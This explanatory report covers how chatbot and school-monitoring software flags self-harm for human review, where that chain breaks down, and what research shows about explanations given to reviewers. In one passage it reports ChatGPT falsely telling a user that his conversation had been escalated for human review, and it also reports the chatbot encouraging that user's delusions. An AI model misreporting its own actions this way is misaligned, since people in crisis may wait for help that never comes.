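| Facebook and Instagram posts | A software flag or a user's report | Meta's review staff | Not stated | Offer support; alert emergency services | Not stated |
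| Meta AI, supervised teenagers | Software finds that a chat suggests risk | People at Meta; training not stated | Not stated | Close the case; alert the parent | Helpline numbers and advice to talk to an adult; nothing stated about the alert |
| ChatGPT, linked teenagers | Software detects possible self-harm | Specially trained, full-time OpenAI employees | Notify parents within an hour of the prompt | Close the case; notify the parent | Crisis resources; nothing stated about the notice |
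| ChatGPT, adults with a trusted contact | Software detects a serious self-harm concern | A small, specially trained team at OpenAI | Review in under an hour | Close the case; notify the contact | Before review, that OpenAI may notify the contact |
| Gaggle | Software detects possible self-harm, violence or bullying | Gaggle employees, then school staff | Not stated | Alert the school; telephone officials; ask police for a wellness check | Not stated |

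OpenAI's two time targets may cover different periods. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told reporters that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. That hour begins when the teenager sends the message, so it includes detecting the risk, waiting for a reviewer, reviewing the case and sending the notification. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour but does not say when the hour starts. If it starts when a reviewer opens the case, the user's total wait could be much longer than an hour.

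Both are aims, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often it meets them. An hour is a long time if a suicide attempt is already under way, though it would be quick for most kinds of moderation. Until a parent or contact responds, the user depends on the chatbot's replies and any helpline it displays.

### Whether OpenAI contacts emergency services

Between August and the end of September 2025, OpenAI became more open to referring self-harm cases to the police, at least for teenagers. In August it was not making such referrals and gave privacy as the reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. When it announced parental controls in September, it said it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

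In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would share only the information that "parents or emergency responders" needed to protect a teenager. The wording allows for OpenAI contacting responders, but the document does not specify when it would do so.

According to the April 2026 post, OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users who may harm themselves, the post describes ChatGPT offering local crisis resources, encouraging them to talk to professionals or people they trust and, in the most serious cases, directing them to seek emergency help. It does not mention OpenAI calling anyone on their behalf.

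Trusted Contact, introduced the following month, did not add an emergency call either. When OpenAI updated its parental controls announcement in July 2026, it kept its statement that it was still working on a process.

OpenAI's stated practice in 2026 is to contact the police itself about threats to others, but to rely on the user, a parent or a trusted contact to call for help in self-harm cases. Under its help page for trusted contacts, however, the company may share related information with authorities where the law requires it or where safety makes it necessary. This permits disclosure but does not set out a procedure for it, so a user could not rely on it in an emergency.

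Meta, by contrast, already contacts emergency services about posts and plans to do the same for chats. Its reviewers can get help to someone who has no parent or friend to notify, but they can also send police to someone who was never in danger, putting that person's privacy and safety at risk.

### Where the path breaks

#### Nobody to notify

A reviewer at OpenAI can correctly recognise a crisis and still have nobody to contact. Parental notices require the parent's and teenager's accounts to be linked, and Trusted Contact requires the user to have named someone who accepted. Both must be set up before the crisis, and the most isolated people may find that hardest. OpenAI also told Engadget that parental notices may take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked.

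Sophie Rottenberg took her own life in early 2025, at 29. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later found nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT. Reiley told NPR that Rottenberg's family, best friend and therapist had not known how serious her condition was. Rottenberg died before Trusted Contact existed, and her case is a strong argument for such a feature. But someone who hides their distress from everyone close to them may also be unwilling to name a contact.

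#### Flags that nobody acts on

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life in spring 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its systems flagged his messages for self-harm and that no person intervened.

OpenAI has expressed sympathy for the family and argues that the complaint quoted selected parts of Raine's chats that need more context. It has also argued in court filings that he breached its terms of service, according to *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper the Observer, republished by the Pulitzer Center. OpenAI does not say in either argument whether a person ever looked at the flags. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment because, it says, first filings often leave out relevant facts. By then a California court had brought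 several similar cases together in one proceeding, which may establish what OpenAI's systems recorded and who saw it.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times. This is compatible with the family's allegation, because software can score every message even when nobody has the job of reading the high scores, but it does not prove the allegation. OpenAI introduced its notices to parents only after Raine's death.

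#### A review that never happened

A user may also believe that a person is reviewing a conversation when nobody is. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed a long exchange in which ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a user named Brooks. Fortune (2025) reports that when Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that the session had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

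Brooks's case concerned delusions, not self-harm, but the same false assurance could be dangerous to someone who is suicidal, because they might wait for help that nobody has sent or stop looking for it elsewhere. The problem matters more now that ChatGPT also gives users real warnings that a trusted contact may be notified. Users need a reliable way to tell these warnings from invented claims. This could be a message outside the chatbot's reply or a record in their account settings.

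#### Reviews that come too late

In autumn 2026 the Observer reported a months-long backlog in OpenAI's human review. The report relies on former staff and mainly concerns threats of violence. Self-harm notifications go to a separate small team, which could work much faster than the company's other reviewers, so the report is weak evidence about how long self-harm cases wait.

A months-long backlog would still matter to someone at risk of suicide whose conversation ended up in the wrong queue. Some people threaten both themselves and others, and software that labels such a conversation as violence could send it to the slower team. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the typical and longest waiting times for each kind of flag.

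#### Reviewers who cannot act alone

A quick review does not guarantee action, because the people who read the conversation may not make the final decision. In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting.

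The company suspended the account but did not tell the police. It said the activity did not amount to a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar became the prime suspect in a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died.

The case concerns violence, but it shows how much the response to a flag depends on the standard for action. Software flagged the conversations, and some of the people who read them were alarmed, but OpenAI's rule for contacting police required imminent danger. The outcome does not show that the managers misjudged what they knew in June. OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may not state the target, means and timing of an attack.

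A similar difficulty arises in self-harm cases, since many people at serious risk never mention a plan or a time. OpenAI's standard for notifying a trusted contact is lower, since reviewers need only decide that a conversation *may* indicate a serious safety concern. A low standard is easier to justify for a message to a friend the user chose than for a police visit.

#### Alerts that do not arrive

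The last step, notifying parents, can also fail. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, reported that its test conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating produced no notices to linked parents. OpenAI says the testers may have started before the controls were fully active and that a technical fault may also have delayed messages. An outside test like this cannot show whether the software missed the conversations, a reviewer closed them, or the system failed to deliver the notices. OpenAI could find out by checking its records of when it flagged each conversation, when a reviewer opened it and when a notice went out.

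## What explanations reviewers can be given, and what is known of what they get

A reviewer who opens a flagged case has to decide whether the software was right. It may help if the flag comes with an explanation of why the software raised it, which can be anything from a one-word category to a written reason. Very little is public about the explanations companies give their reviewers. School-monitoring companies have described their screens in some detail, but Meta and OpenAI have not said whether their reviewers get any explanation.

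### What is public about the reviewer's screen

The fullest description comes from GoGuardian, which sells monitoring software to schools. Its product Beacon sends alerts to school staff, and GoGuardian's *Investigate an alert*, a help page updated in July 2026, describes what they see. A tab called Rationale shows screenshots from the 15 minutes before and after the alert, with the one that triggered it highlighted in yellow. It also shows all the text the software analysed on the page, with flagged terms highlighted. Each alert also has one of five phases, such as Active Planning. GoGuardian's *How Beacon works* also lists the pupil's name, the web address and a risk category.

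The help page warns staff not to judge an alert by the screenshots alone. The words that triggered it may lie outside the visible part of the page, so an innocent-looking screenshot does not mean the software made a mistake. Staff should also read the text around the highlighted terms, because one term in a textbook means much less than the same term repeated across several searches.

The meaning of the highlights is less clear. In a product update, GoGuardian (2021) described them as marking words that "may be related to suicide and self-harm". These could be the words that raised the model's score, or words from a list that a separate program marks afterwards. If they come from a list, some may not have contributed to the alert.

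GoGuardian's lists of alert contents do not include a confidence score. One GoGuardian guide mentions a severity level assessed by AI, while the July help page describes a risk level that an earlier reviewer set by hand. Staff need to know whether they are looking at a colleague's opinion or at part of the AI output they are supposed to check.

Accounts conflict on what Gaggle's reviewers see. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) said that a first reviewer reads the text surrounding "the sentence in question" and passes anything worrying to a second, who looks at the full context and decides how severe and urgent the case is. A Gaggle reviewer writes on the company's blog that they usually receive only a short excerpt and start by checking whether the pupil has other flagged items.

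Keierleber (2022) interviewed eight former Gaggle moderators for *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*. A company spokeswoman told him that contractors, who do most of the first reviews, see only "small snippets of text", but former contractors described reading long chat logs. Moderators faced pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. At that speed, a reviewer might have time to read a highlighted phrase, but hardly a written reason or a summary of earlier messages. Gaggle's chief executive rejected the complaint that reviewers had too little time.

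Gaggle's reference to a "sentence in question" suggests that its software points reviewers to a specific place in the text. The spokeswoman also spoke of passing an item on if there was any doubt about a "particular word or phrase". Neither statement establishes that reviewers' screens highlight those words or give a reason for the flag.

Rosen, of Facebook, wrote in 2017 that reviewers could quickly find the points in a video where viewers' comments, reactions and reports increased. This showed them where to look, but not why the software had flagged the video.

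Companies that buy a ready-made moderation console may get more. Stream's *Reviewing flagged content details*, a training page for its product, lists the conversation context, harm labels, severity levels, confidence scores and information about the user. The page describes what the product offers, but a customer handling self-harm cases may use only part of it.

Meta does not describe the screen on which its staff check flagged chats. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* does not say whether reviewers see a score, a highlight or a reason with the conversation they read.

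The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death suggests that OpenAI's software produced confidence scores. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. If so, more than half of the flags had a confidence of 50% or less, which a reviewer would want to know. These figures are allegations, and they do not show that any reviewer saw the scores.

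### One message, seven explanations

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I can't keep doing this. After Friday nobody will have to worry about me." The writer may be planning suicide, leaving an exhausting job, or moving away from relatives who fuss over them. The table shows seven explanations that could accompany a flag on this message. The message, scores and reasons are all invented.

| Kind of explanation | What the reviewer might read | What it leaves out |
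|---|---|---|
| Category and score | Self-harm/intent, 0.71 | Which words mattered, and how serious the danger is |
| Highlighted words | "can't keep doing this", "Friday", "nobody" | How the words work together, and anything outside the message |
| Policy clause | Covers people who say they intend to harm themselves | Why the clause applies when the writer has not said so directly |
| Severity level with clinical criteria | Behavior: the writer shows urgency and gives a date | Whether a lower level was almost as likely |
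| Counterfactual, the smallest edit that removes the flag | Without "After Friday", the software would not have flagged this | Whether the edited message would be any less worrying |
| Written reason from a language model | The writer feels like a burden and has set a date, which suggests a plan | Other things that could happen on Friday |
| Summary of earlier messages | On Monday the user said they were moving to their sister's on Friday | The user's exact words and tone |

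Only the summary mentions the move. The move makes the innocent reading more likely but not certain, because a person can be moving house and suicidal at the same time. The writer of the reason in the row above might have reached a different conclusion with the same information.

#### Clauses and tags

A policy clause is more useful if the reviewer can see which words it applies to. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested two displays with 25 Snapchat moderators. One put the relevant policy rule next to the post. The other tagged parts of the post, such as the targeted group and the dehumanising words.

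In the Friday message, one tag could mark "nobody will have to worry about me" as feeling like a burden, and another could mark "After Friday" as a date. A reviewer who knew about the move could reject the second tag and still take the first seriously.

Good tags were hard to produce automatically. The best model available to the researchers had an F1 of only about 0.53, so they used explanations that people had written and corrected. They also could not publish Snapchat's internal policies. Outsiders may be unable to read the exact clause even where a company shows it to its reviewers.

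#### Severity criteria

Krishnan and colleagues link each of their four severity levels to what a clinician would do. Indicator calls for no individual intervention beyond making sure resources are available. Ideation calls for talking to the person, planning for their safety and following up. Behavior calls for prompt evaluation, and Attempt is a psychiatric emergency.

Their definition of Ideation covers vague thoughts of death with no specific plan or timeline. "After Friday" looks like a timeline, which is a reason to choose the higher level, Behavior. If the screen showed this criterion, the reviewer would have something definite to check, which a score of 0.71 does not provide. If Friday turned out to be moving day, the case for Behavior would be weaker.

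#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual can show how easily the software's decision would change, but a useful one is difficult to write. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tried to generate counterfactuals automatically for an experiment on anti-Asian hate speech (*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, 2023). The program Polyjuice distorted the tweets or produced nonsense, and ChatGPT changed them too much. The researchers instead wrote their own edits and ran them through the classifier to find ones that removed the flag.

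One of these edits only deleted a hashtag from an insulting tweet about Chinese people. The classifier stopped flagging the tweet, even though the rest was still arguably hateful. Deleting "After Friday" could similarly stop the software from flagging the message, but a reviewer should still be concerned about someone who writes, "I can't keep doing this. Nobody will have to worry about me."

### How software chooses the words to highlight

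Highlighting the text that contributed to a risk score is easy for a program like Facebook's early text classifier, which gave each chunk of text a fixed weight. In a language model, the effect of one word depends on the others, so engineers need a rule for dividing the score among the words.

#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings between its members. Suppose that the software gives "Goodbye everyone, sorry" a score of 0.9. To find out what each word contributed, engineers also score shorter versions of the message:

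- "goodbye" alone scores 0.3, and so does "goodbye" with "everyone".
- "goodbye" with "sorry" scores 0.6.
- Every version without "goodbye" scores 0, including a blank message.

They then add the words one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the score rises at each step.

| Order in which the words arrive | Rise from "goodbye" | Rise from "everyone" | Rise from "sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
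| goodbye, everyone, sorry | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| goodbye, sorry, everyone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| everyone, goodbye, sorry | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| everyone, sorry, goodbye | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| sorry, goodbye, everyone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| sorry, everyone, goodbye | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (the Shapley value)** | **0.55** | **0.10** | **0.25** |

The three averages add up to 0.9, the difference between the score for the full message and the score for a blank one. "Goodbye" would get the strongest highlight. In symbols, the Shapley value of word i is:

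φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words in the message, S is a set of words that does not include word i, and the sum runs over every such set. |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the software's score when it is given only those words. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the message's words in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second bracket is the rise in the score when word i is added to S.

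Three words give eight versions to score, but the 14-word message about Friday gives 16,384. For longer messages, software usually estimates the values from a sample of versions, so the highlights can change slightly from one run to the next. Nguyen and colleagues used a related method called LIME, which makes small changes to a text, scores each changed version and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores.

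#### Integrated gradients

A language model turns words into numbers, so engineers can also feed it something between a blank message and the full one. Integrated gradients uses this to fade the whole message in gradually. At each point it measures the gradient for each word, meaning how quickly the score would rise if that word became slightly stronger. It then averages the gradients over the whole fade:

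IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the software's score, x is the full message, x′ is the blank message, and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (full). Real models use hundreds of numbers for each word, and engineers add up the results for those numbers.

For the three-word message, suppose that each word has just one number, between 0 and 1. Call the numbers g for "goodbye", e for "everyone" and s for "sorry", and let the software calculate its score as:

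F = 0.3g + 0.3gs + 0.3gse⁴

This formula gives the same scores as before whenever each word is either fully present or absent. When all three words have strength α, the gradient for "everyone" is 1.2α⁵, which averages 0.2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The same steps give 0.5 for "goodbye" and 0.2 for "sorry".

These values also add up to 0.9, but "everyone" now counts as much as "sorry", whereas its Shapley value was less than half that of "sorry". Both calculations are correct. They differ because Shapley values depend on how the software scores shortened messages, while integrated gradients depends on how it scores half-faded ones, which nobody could type. A reviewer who sees only coloured words cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from the message and how much from the method.

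### The two methods on a classifier's mistakes

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared the two methods on software that detects toxic comments, and did not cover self-harm. Dhara and Sheth trained a classifier on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 94% of the time, but a program that flagged nothing would have been right 92% of the time, because only 316 of the test comments were toxic. The classifier missed 120 of those and wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments.

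Shapley values tended to highlight a few explicit words, which made correct flags easy to understand. When the classifier wrongly flagged a sarcastic political comment, the highlights showed that it had relied on individual charged words. A reviewer who saw them might recognise the mistake, or might see an alarming word in bright colour and agree with the flag.

Integrated gradients spread credit over more words. Dhara and Sheth suggest that this captures more of the context, especially in long comments, but is harder for people to interpret. In one harmless comment about which the classifier was almost certain, the eight most important fragments included "to" and "http", which seem of little use to a reviewer.

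The highlights were weak and scattered in comments that the classifier missed. They could help an engineer find out what the software fails to detect, but they would not normally help a reviewer, because unflagged comments never reach the queue.

Dhara and Sheth's comparison does not show which method more accurately identifies what the classifier relied on. They discuss selected examples without measuring how common each pattern was, and they chose not to use numerical tests of faithfulness.

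### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation describes what drove the software's output. An unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing, so engineers have to test explanations by changing something and checking whether the software responds as the explanation implies.

To check highlights, they can delete the marked words and score the message again. In the three-word example, deleting "goodbye" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0, so the software relied on it. But "goodbye" alone scores only 0.3, so it cannot be the whole reason for the score. Deleting "sorry" lowers the score by 0.6, far more than its Shapley value of 0.25, because the other two words also lose some of their effect. A reviewer who saw a faint highlight on "sorry" might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the word hardly mattered.

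Simple rules are much easier to explain. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit's community moderators, describes AutoModerator, a tool that flags content matching preset patterns. The matched pattern fully explains each flag, even when the rule is bad.

A category and score are also faithful, but only in the sense that they are the software's output, and they give no reason for it. Engineers can easily check a counterfactual by running the edited message through the software. But it shows only the effect of that one edit, and a different edit might also remove the flag.

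#### Labels added afterwards

Policy clauses and severity levels can mislead reviewers when a company adds them to flags from software that didn't use them. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, applies only its own categories. If a company displayed its own policy clause next to a flag from the endpoint, the reviewer might think the endpoint had applied that clause.

The same problem arises with severity. A company could convert the endpoint's scores into levels, as Krishnan and colleagues did for their test, and print the clinical criteria beside each level. A reviewer might then read that the Friday message showed urgency and intent, when the software had only produced a number above a certain value.

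#### Models that reason from a policy

A model that reads the policy before deciding can at least use the policy's text in its decision. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A company supplies its own written policy with the content, and the model returns a decision and the reasoning that led up to it. The reviewer could see which clause the model cited and how it applied the clause to the message.

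The written reasoning may still leave out what most influenced the decision. A model might respond mainly to the word "nobody" and then produce a sensible paragraph about the date. Engineers could test this by removing the date and, separately, by rewriting the clause so that it no longer covers the message. If the decision stays the same both times, neither the date nor the clause was necessary to it, even if the written reasoning cites them.

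Asking the software for a reason can also make its grades worse, as it did when Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the Reddit posts. A company could avoid this by asking for the reason after the grade, but a reason written afterwards cannot have influenced the grade. It may justify the grade well without describing how the software reached it.

#### Evidence for a risk level

Researchers have also worked on finding the passages that support a risk level. Krishnan and colleagues credit the CLPsych shared tasks, a series of research competitions on language and mental health, with establishing the standard tests for grading suicide risk on social media. In the 2019 competition, each grade applied to a person's posting history, so the evidence could be in a different post from the one a reviewer was reading.

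The 2024 competition gave teams Reddit posts with the risk level already assigned and asked them to highlight the passages that supported that level and summarise the evidence. The organisers compared the highlights with passages that experts had marked. The 2025 competition used series of posts by the same person, and teams looked for evidence of healthier and less healthy states of mind over time.

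Software that highlights evidence of risk could save a reviewer from searching through months of messages, and the reviewer can check each passage directly. But even highlights that match experts' choices may not show what caused a flag. Suppose the word "nobody" triggered the flag, while the evidence finder, trained to pick out what clinicians notice, highlighted "After Friday". The reviewer would think the flag was based on better evidence than it was, and might trust the next one too much.

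### What the explanation leaves out

#### Missing context

The reason for a flag may lie outside the flagged message. Facebook's classifier also used friends' comments, which Facebook called a crucial layer of context. If reviewers had seen highlights only in the post, they would not have known that a worried reply had raised the post's score.

A summary can supply missing context, but whoever designs it has to decide what counts as relevant. OpenAI's safety summaries record earlier signs of risk for ChatGPT to use in its replies. OpenAI reports that in more than 4,000 of its own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages do not show how often a summary contained a serious mistake. OpenAI does not say that its reviewers see the summaries.

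If they did, a summary limited to signs of risk could bias the decision. It might include that the writer of the Friday message had been exhausted for weeks but omit the move to their sister's. Every statement would be true, but the reviewer would miss the best evidence for an innocent reading. A link from each statement to the original message would let the reviewer check the details and read the surrounding messages.

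#### Uncertainty

A language model's explanation can sound as confident for a borderline case as for a clear one. A model might rate Behavior only slightly more likely than Ideation for the Friday message, then write a paragraph that gives reasons only for Behavior. It would be more honest to show both levels and say what would decide between them.

A score of 0.71 measures the software's confidence that the message belongs in a category. Reviewers can easily misread it as a 71% chance that the writer is in danger.

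#### Signals that were absent

Highlights can mark only words that are in the message, so they cannot show that the writer mentioned no method, no earlier attempt and no one who might help. A severity explanation could list these omissions, but the reviewer would have to read the list carefully. A message that does not mention an earlier attempt is not equivalent to a person telling a clinician that there was none, because nobody has asked the writer.

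Krishnan and colleagues note that the same thought carries different weight depending on a person's history and circumstances, and that risk can change quickly, for example after a bereavement. Any one message will leave out much of this. A reviewer's screen could reasonably show "earlier attempt: not mentioned", but shortening that to "earlier attempt: no" would reassure the reviewer without evidence.

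## Whether explanations help reviewers decide better

Explanations can save reviewers time, and some kinds help people make better decisions. But a convincing explanation for a wrong flag can lead a reviewer to a worse decision than no explanation would. Most of the evidence comes from hate speech moderation and medicine. In the experiment closest to self-harm review, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police in response to mental-health crisis calls.

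### Explanations in hate speech moderation

Few published experiments involve professional moderators. Calabrese and colleagues had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the relevant policy rule, and 800 with tags on the harmful words. The order of the three displays varied between moderators. To imitate imperfect software, the researchers made 10% of the posts harmless and attached wrong explanations to another 10%.

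Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. The tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, so moderators could judge about 214 posts an hour instead of 198. The policy rule saved no time. Nine moderators were clearly faster with the tags and three were slower, but all three had used the tags first, when the material was still unfamiliar.

The moderators gained speed, and neither display measurably changed their accuracy, even on posts where the explanation was deliberately wrong. However, the researchers scored their decisions against labels from crowdworkers, who probably knew the policy less well than the moderators did.

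Afterwards, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the tags. A moderator who knows the rules by heart learns little from seeing one again, and only 8% had consistently used the policy rule. Another 80% had looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored it.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how explanations affect the people who read them. They divided 283 crowdworkers into three groups and gave everyone the same 12 tweets, which software had flagged as anti-Asian hate speech. Half of the flags were wrong. One group saw highlighted words, another saw counterfactuals, and the third saw no explanation.

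Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and fear, before and after the task. The total score, on a scale from 6 to 30, rose by 3.4 points without an explanation and by 1.7 with highlights. The researchers suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without reading the whole tweet. That might protect reviewers of self-harm flags from some distress, but it could also lead them to skip the sentence that explains the flag.

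Counterfactuals raised discomfort by 4.1 points among Asian participants and 1.7 points among the others. Asian participants also finished faster, averaging 257 seconds compared with 349 for the others. A company that cared only about speed might therefore give this work to the people it makes most uncomfortable. A similar problem could arise if a company assigned self-harm cases to reviewers who had experienced suicidal thoughts.

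The study is weak evidence about accuracy. It reports higher accuracy with highlights than with counterfactuals, but the averages it gives, 47.6% and 46.5%, are too close together to match the size of the effect it calculates. Both are also below the 50% expected from random guessing on these tweets, which the researchers had chosen because the software was unsure about them.

### Choosing in advance when to trust the software

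Reviewers can also decide in advance which kinds of cases the software may handle alone. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this with 240 crowdworkers. Each participant searched a collection of comments and wrote at least ten rules. A quarter saw no model output and wrote keyword rules that flagged every comment containing a chosen word. The others saw how a model had classified the comments and wrote rules of the form "trust the model when the comment contains this word".

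For example, one good rule for Wikipedia comments was to trust the model when a comment contained the word "you", because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. Rules like this identify comments on which the model is reliable, but the model still decides whether to flag each one.

The rules for trusting the model gave higher precision than the model alone. They also beat the plain keyword rules on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, but not on Reddit comments, which were less like it. The model itself did poorly on the Reddit comments, with precision reaching only 58% even at a very strict threshold.

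Explanations helped people write rules faster but did not make the rules better. Some participants saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model, and many copied words from it. On Reddit, this group's rules had lower overall precision than those of people who saw only the model's decisions.

Lai and colleagues proposed the method for large numbers of fairly low-stakes decisions. In self-harm moderation, it might suit the automatic display of a helpline, but not an alert to a parent. In their test, they also ignored any comment that no rule covered. A company that ignored self-harm flags for the same reason would miss many people who express themselves indirectly.

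### When a convincing reason is wrong

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot, "Gave my guitar to Sam today. Won't be needing it." The software flags the message as high risk and gives a reason: "The user is giving away a valued possession, which can be a warning sign of suicide." The claim about warning signs is true, and the reason fits the message.

The reviewer now looks through the conversation for signs of despair and finds "I'm so done with this" from the day before. The reviewer takes this as confirmation, and the company alerts the teenager's parents. In fact, the teenager was fed up with guitar lessons and had written a week earlier about taking up the drums. The reviewer might have noticed this if they had read the conversation without a theory in mind.

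This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software did not prompt it. In the guitar case, the reviewer followed wrong advice. The opposite mistake would be to close a case because the software rated it low risk, without noticing that the teenager had also said goodbye to Sam.

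Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

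The Snapchat moderators did not show a similar drop, possibly because a moderator can check a tag against a short post in seconds, while a radiologist has no such simple check. Self-harm review probably falls in between, because a reviewer can easily check whether a message mentions a date but would find it much harder to tell whether the writer is in danger.

A reviewer's confidence in a decision is a poor safeguard against error. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the tool, but their confidence was not related to whether its suggestion was right.

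Written reasons may be especially persuasive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, judge whether tutors had praised students well. Written reasons made participants more likely to accept the software's wrong answers and less likely to reject its right ones. Highlighted words had neither effect. Experienced tutors also often overruled the software when it was right, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical is not enough to solve the problem.

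### Remedies and their costs

#### Showing both sides

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of help for people reporting illegal posts under European law. The study asked 450 ordinary internet users to choose the legal provision that each post broke. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. Each person who had help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

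| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The small difference in accuracy when the advice was right could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that showing both sides produces more correct decisions overall if the software is wrong more than about one time in seven. If the advice were wrong half the time, people would decide correctly about 78% of the time when shown both sides and 66% when shown a single suggestion. Showing both sides adds roughly half a minute per decision.

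The most harmful errors were near misses, where the software suggested a plausible provision close to the correct one. People found it easier to reject a suggestion that had nothing to do with the post. In self-harm review, a near miss would be a severity level one step too high or too low, and Krishnan and colleagues found that software often makes this mistake.

#### Adding what the reviewer has missed

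An explanation can accurately describe why the software flagged a message without telling the reviewer anything useful. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a model to point out evidence that an earlier judgement had left out. They define the value of a piece of evidence as:

value = best accuracy with the earlier judgement and the evidence − best accuracy with the earlier judgement alone

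Suppose that software flags 100 messages, 60 of them from people at risk. A reviewer who knows only that the messages were flagged will be right most often by treating everyone as at risk, which is correct 60 times. Suppose also that 30 of the writers mentioned an innocent plan, such as moving house, and that only five of those 30 are at risk. If the reviewer closes those 30 cases and acts on the other 70, they are right 25 times in the first group and 55 times in the second. Knowing who mentioned a plan therefore raises the reviewer's accuracy from 60% to 80%. Highlighting a phrase that is equally common among people who are at risk and people who are not would not improve accuracy, however convincing the phrase looked.

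The researchers tested their model's signals with 232 crowdworkers, who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. All participants saw the verdict of one group of earlier raters. They were right 60.9% of the time when they also saw the signals, 49.8% when they saw only the verdict, and 48.2% when they also saw another model's prediction. That prediction was highly informative in theory, but seeing it without an explanation did not help participants judge more accurately.

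This is encouraging for self-harm review, where the missing evidence is often in an earlier message. But the method needs cases with known answers to learn from. The model can also miss rare kinds of evidence, which could matter a great deal in an emergency.

#### Describing the risk instead of recommending an action

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how the wording of advice affects decisions about people in a mental-health crisis. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in distress. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might become violent.

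The researchers randomly changed the man's race and religion. Participants who decided without software showed no measurable bias. Some groups then received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

When the model recommended an action ("you should call for police help"), clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and the public's were 1.55 times as high. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, neither group showed a significant racial difference. The pattern was the same for Muslim men.

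A self-harm reviewer's screen could similarly show "mentions giving away a possession" instead of "alert the parent". But people can ignore a description even when it is right. Descriptive flags from an unbiased model still influenced clinicians but had no clear effect on members of the public. Descriptions may therefore work best for reviewers with enough training to know what a warning sign means.

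#### Hiding doubtful predictions

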